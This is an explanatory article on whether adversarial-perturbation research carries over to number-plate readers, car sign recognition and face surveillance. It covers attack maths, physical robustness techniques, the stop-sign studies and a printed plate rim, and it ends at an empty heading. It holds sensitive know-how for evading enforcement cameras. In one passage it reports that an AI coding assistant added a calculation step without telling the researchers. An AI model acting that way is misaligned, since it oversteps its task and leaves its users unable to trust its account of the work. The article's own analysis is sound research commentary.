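# Whether adversarial perturbation research transfers to defending speed cameras, self-driving perception and face recognition

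## What is an adversarial perturbation, and where does it enter a camera system?

An adversarial perturbation is an alteration computed to make an image-recognition model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the classic laboratory case, the perturbation changes the pixels of a photograph too faintly for a person to see. A neural network that labelled the original correctly then gives the altered copy an unrelated label, often with high confidence. Other perturbations are visible, such as an adversarial patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one area, that misleads a model even though a person looking at the same scene sees only an odd sticker.

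By 2004 researchers had shown that simple spam filters were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Interest grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks, the kind of model that now does most image recognition. They also found that a perturbation computed for one network could fool another trained on different images.

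Such networks now process camera images to fine speeding drivers, read road signs for cars and pick faces out of a crowd. Each of these systems has a lens, a sensor, several pieces of software and often a person between the altered object and any effect on people, and a perturbation has to get through all of them.

### Searching for the worst small change

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to make a number called the loss small. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this search its standard form, which with a size limit reads:

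maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. θ is the network's parameters and L is the loss. The perturbation is δ, and ε is the attacker's limit on its size, which is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a robin that a network recognises with 98.23% confidence. The network misclassifies the bird after a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range.

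The limit ε stands in for "a person would not notice", and researchers can choose a different constraint. Mądry and colleagues write the problem for any set of permitted changes. The set is very different for someone with a sticker, who can change the pixels under it as much as they like, but no others.

The attacker uses the gradient, which was also used to train the network, to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent, the method Mądry and colleagues favoured, takes many smaller steps and brings the perturbation back inside the limit after each one. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead lowers the loss for that answer.

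### Why a small change moves the output so far

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect of small perturbations using the simplest classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results into a score. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, each change raises the score. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. Because a photograph has so many pixels, the score can change a lot even when ε is small.

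*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives a toy example in which a computed pattern moves each input by 0.5. This raises the underlying score from about −2 to about +1.5, and the probability of class "A" from 12% to 82%. Random noise of the same size, which is closer to ordinary camera grain, has almost no effect on average because its changes to the score go in both directions and cancel.

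Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small perturbations to fool them, because designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. Their one-step attack made one network misread 89.4% of a set of altered handwritten digits. They also changed a network's label for a photograph with a perturbation about as small as the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

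Researchers still dispute whether linearity is the whole explanation. Another influential account is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label in ordinary images but not after a small perturbation. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that much of the vulnerability comes from superposition. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can activate one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. As in the linear account, many tiny effects add up because they have the same sign. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect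 of adversarial training because they couldn't directly control the amount of superposition.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats superposition as sufficient but not necessary to cause the weakness. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a way to connect the accounts, in which adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features and so leaves it fewer features to pack in. That paper still leaves the origin of adversarial examples an open question.

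The dispute has some bearing on street cameras. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* argues that correlations in the training data constrain how features overlap, and that these overlaps determine which perturbations work and why they transfer between networks. If that is right, perturbations should transfer best between networks trained on similar data, and a manufacturer's private image collection may give its product some unintended protection. This is a guess from theory that only tests on products can settle.

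### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing the gradient requires the network's parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker has them and black-box if not. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, which fall in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Designers can use white-box results to see how badly a system could fail. Black-box attacks are the realistic case for products on the street, since manufacturers rarely publish their models.

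A black-box attacker can query the target repeatedly and learn from its answers. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is feasible with an online service. But a speed camera returns no score, and the driver learns the outcome by post, if at all. The attacker can instead compute a pattern on a surrogate model, which they can inspect and use in place of the unknown target. They then rely on attack transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on the target. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) assumes an attacker who can alter the road sign but has no access to the car's recognition system, and so can only hope that the pattern transfers.

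The attacker's goal depends on the model's task. Against an object detector, a hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. Against a model that identifies people or number plates, dodging means avoiding correct recognition, and impersonation means being recognised as a specific other person or plate. Impersonation is generally harder, because any wrong answer is enough for dodging. Printed eyeglass frames, which NIST gives as an example of an early physical attack on face recognition, were used for both.

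### How the three systems work

An enforcement camera measures a car's speed separately from identifying the car. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Speed Safety Camera (SSC) Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023), radar, lidar (which measures with laser light) or sensors in the road record the speed, and images identify the vehicle's owner, its driver or both. Other systems time the car between two points and divide the distance by the time. A person or a plate reader (ALPR in the US, ANPR in the UK) finds the number plate in the image and reads its characters.

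A pattern on a plate cannot change the speed a radar measures, but it can interfere with identifying the car. Cameras that time a car between two points are a partial exception, because the software usually matches the car at both ends by its plate and cannot calculate an average speed without a match. The attacker is a speeding driver who controls the surface of one plate and wants to dodge (avoid being identified), since impersonation (being identified as another car) would send the fine to a stranger.

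A car's perception system looks for signs, lane markings and obstacles in each frame of video. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides sign reading into detection, which locates the sign in the image, and classification, which decides what kind of sign it is. Tracking software then links detections from frame to frame, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. In a car with only driver assistance, the result may be just a symbol on the dashboard. The likely attacker is a saboteur who endangers other people by altering a sign or the road surface. The saboteur need not own or ride in the car, and can't control which model of car passes, its speed or the weather.

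Surveillance face matching starts by finding faces in video. A network then turns each face into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The network is trained so that vectors from two pictures of the same person are closer together than vectors from pictures of different people. The system compares each new vector with a watchlist of vectors made from reference photographs, and raises an alert if the similarity passes a threshold. The operator sets this threshold, and raising it means fewer false alerts but more missed people. Dodging therefore means moving one's vector far enough from one's own watchlist entry, and impersonation means moving it close enough to somebody else's.

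A wanted person would try to dodge recognition. So might someone who has nothing to fear from the police but objects to a record of where they go. Guo and colleagues count protection from unauthorised face recognition among the beneficial uses of these techniques. The same pattern could serve both people, but the wanted person needs to get past one camera operation, while the other needs something they can wear every day, in front of every camera, for years.

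### From the scene to the consequence

All three systems run through the same stages.

| Stage | Enforcement camera | Car | Face surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Number plate | Sign, marking or obstacle | Face |
| Light and lens | Daylight, flash or infrared lamp | Daylight or headlamps, at a closing distance | Whatever light the street has, often from above |
| Sensor | A few images per car | Continuous video | Continuous video |
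| Detector | Finds the plate | Finds the sign or obstacle | Finds the face |
| Recogniser | Reads the characters | Decides what it is | Computes the vector |
| System logic | Joins plate, speed and registration | Tracks, remembers, plans | Compares with watchlist and threshold |
| Person | Reviewer, where there is one | Driver, where there is one | Operator who checks the alert |
| Action | A fine, or none | Brake, steer or carry on | A stop, or none |

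A physical attack enters at the top of the table, by changing the object or the light that falls on it. A digital attack enters between the sensor and the detector, so the attacker needs access to the image data. This is possible in principle, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) includes an attack that intercepts a camera's data before the computer's operating system processes it. But someone who has broken into the equipment that far has simpler ways to do harm, and a driver or pedestrian has no such access.

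Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. The rate means little unless the reader knows which effect they counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plate pattern misleads a recogniser in 90% of trials on image files. It still works after printing and photography in 60% of those cases, half of those also work on the product's unknown model, and a reviewer lets half of the resulting errors through. The chance that the attack succeeds at every stage is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.135, or 13.5%. Only this figure measures system-level success, where the whole product does the wrong thing.

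An attack's chance of success also depends on how the car combines detections over time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that three of the four car models they tested keep a sign in memory from the moment of detection until the car has passed it. Hiding a sign from such a car requires an attack to succeed in every stretch of the approach where the system could detect the sign, while making a false sign appear requires success in only one. If there are five stretches, each with an independent 50% chance of success, hiding succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, about 3%, and appearing with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, about 97%, whereas a frame-by-frame average would give 50% for both.

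The gap also appears in real measurements. Wang and colleagues re-measured a well-known sticker attack on stop signs, with full knowledge of the target model. The attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average across six distance bands, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. They estimated that system-level success, which takes the car's memory into account, was 6.6%.

Per-frame figures can also overstate or understate the effect of an attack on cameras that track people. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that losing a person in one frame may have little practical effect if the tracker recovers the identity over time, while a modest-looking attack can be more serious than an impressive one if it permanently leaves the tracker with the wrong identity.

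### Three senses of "transfer"

People who ask whether this research transfers to deployed systems may have any of three things in mind.

Digital attacks assume that the attacker can modify the model's input directly. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) acknowledges that this is difficult in the real world, but treats digital attacks as the basis for physical ones. Ji and colleagues split a physical attack into four steps: compute the perturbation, manufacture it, let the camera capture it, and then attack the model. Because the camera loses detail and the light and angle vary, a physical perturbation has to be substantially larger than a digital one. Physical attackers therefore tend to give up invisibility, even with current methods for making patterns robust.

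Transfer from a surrogate model to an unknown product is a separate problem, which arises even when the printing is perfect. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples computed on it, but only 40.9% of those computed on a second network that had undergone adversarial training. The second network misclassified 19.6% of the examples computed on the first. Both networks had the same task and data. Guo and colleagues distinguish transfer across architectures, tasks and datasets, and an attacker who computes a pattern on a public model and tries it on a commercial plate reader may face all three at once.

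The remaining sense of "transfer" is the step from research to a working defence. Adversarial training aims to make a network resist the changes that the formula permits, so a network that withstands faint changes to every pixel may still be fooled by a sticker. Protection can be partial even against the permitted changes. Mądry and colleagues' network for small colour photographs classified 46% of them correctly under the strongest attack they tried. NIST also reports that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

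An attack that succeeds in one sense may fail in another. For example, a pattern can still work after it is printed but fail on the product's model. An attack can also fail on the road for reasons unrelated to any defence, such as when a car's software has stored a sign it detected two seconds earlier.

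## How can a computed pattern survive printing, distance and changing light?

A faint perturbation depends on exact pixel values, and almost nothing on a street preserves them. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI, altered a photograph of a cat so that a network labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the altered picture by as little as 0.2% made the network label it a cat again. A pattern in a physical attack has to survive much larger changes.

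### From the printer to the sensor

Printing damages the pattern first, because a printer can produce only some colours and gets many of those slightly wrong. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) prepared patterns for 3D printing by allowing for errors of 15% or more of the full range in each colour channel. An error of 15% is nearly ten times the 4/255 change that was enough to make a network misread a photograph of a robin.

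Distance then removes detail. The sign classifiers that researchers attacked in 2017 and 2018 typically took images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each pixel covered about 2.4 cm of a 76 cm stop sign. Finer detail blends together. If a pattern brightens one point by four units and darkens its neighbour by four, the two changes cancel when they fall within the same pixel. The same mixing happens when software resizes an image before analysing it, as Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*.

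Viewing the pattern at an angle squeezes it in one direction, motion and poor focus blur it, and compression discards fine detail. Glare adds light and erases the pattern wherever it pushes pixels to their maximum brightness. Automatic exposure adjusts the whole frame based on its contents, so the same sticker can have different pixel values against a bright sky and against dark trees.

Blur, resizing and compression mostly destroy fine detail, so physical attackers use large, high-contrast shapes. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) confined their changes to graffiti-like patches on a stop sign, because drivers are used to ignoring graffiti. Digital attacks often alter the background of a photograph too, but nobody can repaint everything behind a road sign. Keeping the changes on the sign avoided this problem.

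### Averaging over many views

Visible patterns can still fail when the view changes. The main remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced. The attacker simulates many views of the object and looks for one pattern that works well on average:

maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ] over x′

Here x is the original image or surface design and x′ is the altered version. Each t is a transformation that changes how the object appears to the camera, such as making it smaller, rotated by ten degrees and a little darker. T is the range of transformations the attacker expects, with a probability for each, and E is the average weighted by those probabilities. P(c | t(x′)) is the probability the network assigns to c, the wrong label the attacker wants, for the altered object in that view. d measures how different the altered and original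 objects look in the same view, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping that difference small.

No computer can average over every possible view, so at each step the attacker draws a random batch of views, averages their gradients and uses the result to adjust the pattern.

Suppose an attacker is choosing between a fine pattern and a coarse one for a sign that a camera will see from three distances. The loss for the wanted label is −log P, so lower is better for the attacker. Ignoring the concealment term, with invented probabilities:

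| Pattern | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | P = 0.98, loss 0.02 | P = 0.10, loss 2.30 | P = 0.01, loss 4.61 | 2.31 |
| Coarse | P = 0.70, loss 0.36 | P = 0.60, loss 0.51 | P = 0.50, loss 0.69 | 0.52 |

An attacker who optimised only for 5 metres would pick the fine pattern, but the coarse one does better on average. Taking the logarithm increases the coarse pattern's advantage, because the fine pattern gains only 0.34 at 5 metres but loses 3.92 at 20 metres, where it is almost certain to fail.

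Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. Under random changes in scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as another wrong object in 16%, and as a turtle in 2%. A printed baseball was given its target label, "espresso", in only 59%.

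These results are stronger evidence about rotation and lighting than about distance. The simulation for the printed objects covered every rotation and a fourfold range of brightness, but the longest camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest. As a car approaches a sign from 25 metres to 5 metres, the sign grows fivefold in the camera's image. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and the perturbation is not guaranteed to work outside the range the attacker chose. A fixed enforcement camera that photographs every car at about the same spot should therefore be an easier target than a car's camera, other things being equal.

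### Colours, edges and slanted views

Attackers can also add penalties to the optimisation that steer it away from patterns that won't print well. Eykholt and colleagues used a non-printability score devised by Sharif and colleagues, who made the printed eyeglass frames:

NPS = Σ_{q in pattern} Π_{p in printable set} |q − p|

For each colour q in the pattern, the score is the product of q's distances from all the colours p that the printer can produce. If q matches any of them, the product is zero. With only two printable greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pattern colour of 0.8 gets no penalty, while 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Athalye and colleagues instead included random colour errors among the transformations, which suited a 3D printer whose colours varied from one print to the next.

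Another penalty, total variation, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

TV = Σ_{i,j} √[(p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²]

Here p_{i,j} is the value of the pixel in column i and row j. An area of flat colour scores zero, and a fine checkerboard scores very high. Bagley and colleagues found that this penalty made almost no difference to how well patterns worked on image files, where they don't have to survive printing or camera blur.

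In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) simulated slanted views of a sign by randomly moving its four corners, which reproduces how a flat object looks from different positions. They also varied its size and brightness. Athalye and colleagues had to wrap their patterns around a curved object. For any single pose, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface design plus a constant, so the attacker can trace an error in the picture back to the design. Because simulation may miss physical effects, Eykholt and colleagues also used photographs of real signs at various distances, angles and light levels.

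### The stop-sign dispute

In July 2017 researchers disagreed about whether any physical pattern could threaten a moving car. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that a car sees a sign from so many distances and angles that a pattern would cause errors in only a few frames, which a majority vote over recent frames would correct.

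Researchers printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and counted how many of the patterns that had worked on image files failed in the photographs. Against YOLO, a widely used object detector, the failure rate of one multi-step attack rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one case it labelled a sign a sports ball, but only for two frames.

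The photographs were weaker evidence than the failure rates suggest, because YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres. Greater distance did not always help the detector, either. One coarser pattern, computed on a sign classifier, failed 70% of the time at the shorter distance but only 22% at the longer one. The largest gap in the argument was that Lu and colleagues tested only patterns computed for a single view.

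Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* reports that OpenAI responded within five days. Athalye recomputed his cat picture using random scales, rotations and shifts, and the new version fooled the classifier throughout that range.

Eykholt and colleagues tested computed patterns on real stop signs. They trained two sign classifiers, one mostly on American signs and one mostly on German signs, and used full knowledge of each classifier to compute the patterns. In stationary tests, they photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. In drive-by tests, they drove toward the signs from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth video frame.

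Black and white stickers made the first classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all the stationary photographs and in 84.8% of the drive-by frames. A poster covering the whole sign worked in every frame. Stickers computed for the second classifier worked in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of drive-by frames. This result rebuts the majority-vote argument, since an error in 84.8% of frames would usually win the vote. Some of the margins were narrow, however. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the first classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

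Neither team tested the recognition system of a production car. Lu and colleagues mainly attacked a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole scene, whereas Eykholt and colleagues cropped each sign out by hand and gave it to a classifier.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' images. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they did about as well on altered signs as on real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping and resizing had removed most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are also imprecise, so the pattern reaches the part that assigns the label in a slightly different position each time.

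Eykholt and colleagues partly tested this objection by cropping images at random while keeping most of the sign in view. The stickers produced the intended wrong label in 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% and 100%, respectively. Imprecise cropping weakened the attack but did not stop it, though the experiment tested only classifiers.

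By December the sceptics had fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) computed patterns from videos of approaches to stop signs. The patterns had to alter the sign heavily to work in new videos. When they pasted one into the video digitally, Faster R-CNN found the sign in only 1 of 110 frames. When they printed it and stuck it on a real sign, the detector found the sign in 121 of 185 frames (65%). It found a smaller, unaltered sign nearby in 58% of frames, so there is no evidence that the printed pattern had any effect overall.

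A much more extreme pattern did work. Faster R-CNN detected the stop sign with this pattern in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the unaltered sign nearby. Patterns confined to a small area of the sign only occasionally fooled the detector.

The same experiments showed the advantage of a coarse pattern. Halving an image's resolution and then restoring it undid all ten of the faint perturbations computed for single images but barely affected the large ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that faint perturbations work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, while large ones contain shapes that the network recognises.

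Later work confirmed that detectors were vulnerable, though fooling them could require conspicuous changes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that the original stop-sign stickers were insufficient against detectors, and extends the method to make detectors miss real signs or report signs that do not exist. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes an attack on Faster R-CNN with changes so obvious that a person would probably notice them, but would still recognise the sign as a stop sign. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that changes to signs are hard to hide because sign designs are plain and the changes must be large enough for the camera to capture.

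Lu and colleagues were therefore right that the patterns of mid-2017 would not fool a detector on a moving car. They expected adversarial examples to have little practical impact if nobody could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints, but they left open whether anyone could. Patterns designed for many views soon did much better than those they had tested.

### Altering the camera's view

An attacker can also alter the camera instead of the object. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly transparent sticker with small coloured dots over a lens. The dots are so close to the lens that they are far out of focus, and each appears as a faint blurred spot. Each affected pixel becomes (1 − α) × its original colour + α × the colour of the dot, where α is largest at the centre of the spot and falls towards the edge.

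Fine patterns are impossible under these conditions, so Li and colleagues photographed 50 printed dots and fitted the formula to the results to learn what was possible. Using full knowledge of the target classifier, they then searched for the best positions and colours for up to ten dots. The sticker was meant to make the classifier label every object of one kind, such as a computer keyboard, as another, such as a mouse. With a real camera, it produced the intended wrong label about half the time (Li and colleagues report both 49.6% and 52%), and the classifier's accuracy fell to 27%. *AdvRain* (2023) describes a similar attack whose spots resemble raindrops.

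A sticker on the lens moves with the camera, so its spots stay the same size in the image however far away the object is. But the attacker must be able to touch the lens, which rules out most strangers' cars. Someone who can reach a roadside camera could cover it instead, but with a sticker the camera still appears to work.

Sitawarin and colleagues put printed images under a sheet of ridged lenses that shows different pictures from different heights, so that a driver and a car's camera might see different signs. In an indoor test from 1.9 metres, their classifier correctly read whichever sign was visible from the camera's position. This attack needs no adversarial perturbation or knowledge of the model, and making the network more resistant to perturbations would not stop it.

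### How much success is lost outside the computer

Patterns lose very different amounts of their effect between digital and physical tests, so no single correction fits them all. Athalye and colleagues' simulated objects produced the attacker's chosen label in 83.4% of views on average. Their printed turtle did about as well, but their baseball did much worse. Lu and colleagues' milder stop-sign pattern apparently lost all its effect.

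In *DARTS*, some results were better on the road than in simulation. Sitawarin and colleagues altered pictures of traffic signs and simulated changes in angle, brightness and size, and their classifier gave the intended wrong label in 36.7% of cases. When they drove towards printed versions at about 16 km/h, the rate was 92.8% of the frames in which the system detected a sign. The rate was higher because they printed only two of these signs, both chosen for doing well in simulation. For altered logos, meant to be classified as traffic signs, the rate fell from 65.1% in simulation to 52.5% on the road, again with two chosen examples.

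Choosing the best patterns is fair for testing what a determined attacker could do, since the attacker needs only one good sign. But 92.8% is not the chance that any given pattern will work. The figure also leaves out frames in which the detector found nothing, so it measures the classifier more than the whole system.

Recent work has made patterns more tolerant of distance but has not solved the problem. Bagley and colleagues built patches from areas of flat colour and used optimisation to adjust the boundaries between them, so that there was less fine detail to lose. They tested the patches against a person detector and measured its average precision, a score that accounts for both missed people and false detections. The test was set up so that the score was 100 without a patch. A patch of random noise reduced it to 92, an older adversarial patch to 25, and the best new patch to 16.

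The physical tests used a screen to display the patches in front of life-sized cardboard figures, which kept the position and lighting the same for every patch. The new patches generally beat the old one between 2 and 9 metres and from most angles. All the patches tended to become less effective with distance, though their effect varied widely for unexplained reasons. On real people who moved and turned, the patches failed in most positions.

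Those physical results were for a detector whose parameters the researchers knew. The new patches also worked to some extent on other detectors when tested on image files, though the average precision of Faster R-CNN stayed at about 70. An attacker in the street usually has to use a physical pattern against an unknown model. Bagley and colleagues tried this and wrote that the results were not good enough to report.

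This kind of omission makes it hard to estimate risk from published figures. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a risk-assessment tool that covers digital and physical attacks and draws on a dataset of success rates from the research literature. The tool searches for results from conditions similar to those of the system being assessed, which is more sensible than applying one rate everywhere. But the dataset can't include failures that researchers never publish, so the tool's estimates for physical attacks on unknown models may well be too high.

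## Can a printed pattern stop a camera from reading a number plate?

A plate reader runs two models in turn, and a pattern on or near a number plate can cause an error in either one. The first model, a detector, finds the plate in the picture and draws a box around it. Software crops the picture to that box and passes it to the second model, which turns the pixels into characters. Each model also gives a confidence score, and the software usually discards results that score too low.

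If the detector misses the plate, the system has no number to record. If it draws the box in the wrong place, the model that reads the characters gets too much background or only part of the plate. That model can also misread a well-placed crop, and the wrong number may belong to nobody or to another driver.

For dodging, an attacker only needs the plate reader to get one character wrong. Suppose the reader gets each of seven characters right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then reads the whole plate correctly about 93% of the time (0.99⁷). If a pattern cuts the accuracy on one character to 20%, the accuracy on the whole plate falls to about 19%. For impersonation, the attacker has to make the reader mistake specific characters for specific others and still read the rest correctly.

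In an early physical attack from 2019, Zha, Meng and colleagues (*RoLMA*) used light instead of a printed pattern. They shone five computed spots onto a plate to make HyperLPR, an open-source Chinese plate reader whose parameters they had, misread it. On image files, the computed spots caused a wrong reading 97.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% for random spots, so the effect came from the computation and not from glare in general. They then filmed a parked car from 2 to 3 metres away, and HyperLPR misread the plate in 843 of 922 frames (91.43%). That rate excludes another 678 frames they discarded as blurred, and they did not test the lights on a moving car.

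### A printed rim around the plate

Texas bans stickers on number plates, and lit devices that interfere with reading them. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) looked for an attack that would not alter the plate. They printed a patterned rim, called SPAR, and mounted it behind the plate so that it was visible on all sides.

The researchers attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, with full access to both of its models. They made one rim for disruption, where any failure to read the plate would do, and another for impersonation of a number that differed from the real one by two characters. The attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing. Two AI assistants, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote all the code. They also suggested the two most important techniques, and one of them added a step to the calculation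 without telling the researchers.

A pattern outside the plate shouldn't affect the second model, because a good crop leaves it out. Kalidasu and Ganapathy therefore computed the rim to make the detector draw too large a box. They measured the box with a standard score, intersection over union:

IoU = area that the box and the rim's outline share ÷ area that either of them covers

The rim's outer edge is 1.6 times as wide and as tall as the plate, so a box that fits the plate tightly scores 1/1.6² = 0.39, while a box that covers the whole rim scores 1. When the box grows, the crop includes part of the rim beside the real characters, which also become smaller in the image that the second model receives. The same optimisation lowers the detector's confidence and steers the second model towards wrong characters.

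The finished rims had large shapes that looked like "w", "3" and "M". Kalidasu and Ganapathy believe these shapes work by activating the features the model uses to read real characters. Researchers had earlier suggested much the same about the large patterns that fooled stop-sign detectors.

The researchers tested the rims by photographing the car from 5 to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side, in sunlight, at dusk, and at night under dim street lighting or with a flash. They also flew a drone behind the car in sunlight to vary the camera's height. For comparison, they added the same rims digitally to photographs of the bare plate.

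| Measure | Disruption rim | Impersonation rim |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct reads, rim added digitally | 72.5% | 56.7% |
| Fall in correct reads, printed rim | 49.2% | 39.8% |
| Chosen false plate read, rim added digitally | not applicable | 15.9% |
| Chosen false plate read, printed rim | not applicable | 13.8% |

Printed rims worked best in full sun for blocking correct reads, which fell by 60%, and at dusk for impersonation, which succeeded 17.8% of the time. The 60% fall is relative to the plate reader's performance without a rim, which was far from perfect at long range. If it had read 80 out of 100 photographs correctly without a rim, a 60% fall would leave 32 correct reads.

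Lighting may explain part of the gap between the digital and printed results, since a rim added digitally to a night photograph does not darken with the scene. Viewing angle made little difference to the printed rims. Distance mattered more, but mostly because the plate reader itself did worse on distant plates.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy compared their rims with a bare plate, not with an ordinary decorated frame, so some of the disruption might come from having any busy pattern around the plate. This can't explain the impersonation results, because a random border would hardly ever turn two particular characters into two chosen ones, and their rims did so in 13.8% of photographs.

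Further digital tests suggest that the computation matters. When Kalidasu and Ganapathy left out the simulation of slanted views, correct reads roughly doubled, though the weaker rim still prevented a good share of them. When they left out the total variation penalty, which discourages abrupt changes in the pattern, correct reads almost doubled and impersonation almost completely failed. Bagley and colleagues had found that this penalty made hardly any difference on image files. The results probably differ because Kalidasu and Ganapathy had only 240 training photographs, so without the penalty the optimisation produced patterns that suited those photographs and few others.

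### Why the rim helped at night

Under a flash at night, the disruption rim made the plate reader work better. Correct reads rose by 35%, missed plates fell by 44.3% and misreads fell by 22%.

Number plates are retroreflective (they return light towards its source), so under the flash the plate was very bright against a dark background. The main difficulty was finding the plate. Once the detector had found it, the characters were easy to read. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the rim helped the detector find the plate. They had computed the rim so that the detector would draw a box around it, and a box around the rim also contains the plate. The matt paper returned little of the flash, so the pattern was presumably too dim to interfere with the bright characters.

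They did not test this explanation separately. They also did not test a rim that reflects light as the plate does, so the result counts against paper rims but not necessarily against every rim. It is still their most relevant finding for enforcement cameras that use a flash.

### The legal argument and the limits of the test

Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their rim is legal in Texas because it does not cover the plate or stick to it. State law forbids coatings and coverings that make a plate harder to read, as well as attached stickers, decals, emblems "or other insignia". They cite *United States v. Granado*, which held that a plate frame is not an insignia, and two cases which held that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the plate's text, which their rim does not. The argument is plausible, but these cases were about frames, and a court or legislature could treat a pattern computed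 to defeat a camera differently. Other places have their own rules.

The rim was made for one car, one plate and one plate reader, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy don't claim it would work on others. They did not test it with an infrared camera, and they chose not to test commercial plate readers because they did not want to help anyone attack one.

Their only evidence that the attack transfers comes from two sizes of the same detector. The disruption rim lowered the smaller detector's confidence by 20.5% and the larger one's by 14.2%. They used the larger one for most of the photographs because the smaller one often missed distant plates even without a rim. Testing on the larger detector was slightly harder than attacking the exact model they had optimised against, but much easier than attacking a product whose models are unknown.

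The Blaze (2026) reports a larger effect from another project, Scarecrow, but there is less evidence for it. Max Harari's patterned plate frame reportedly cut a detector's confidence from 0.84 to 0.00, which would hide the plate completely. Harari designed the pattern to withstand simulated blur, rotation and changes in brightness. He says he has not tried it on a camera from Flock Safety, the US company whose networked plate readers he wants to defeat. By comparison, the disruption rim in SPAR's physical tests lowered the detector's confidence by only 17.8% on average.

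### Attacks on commercial software

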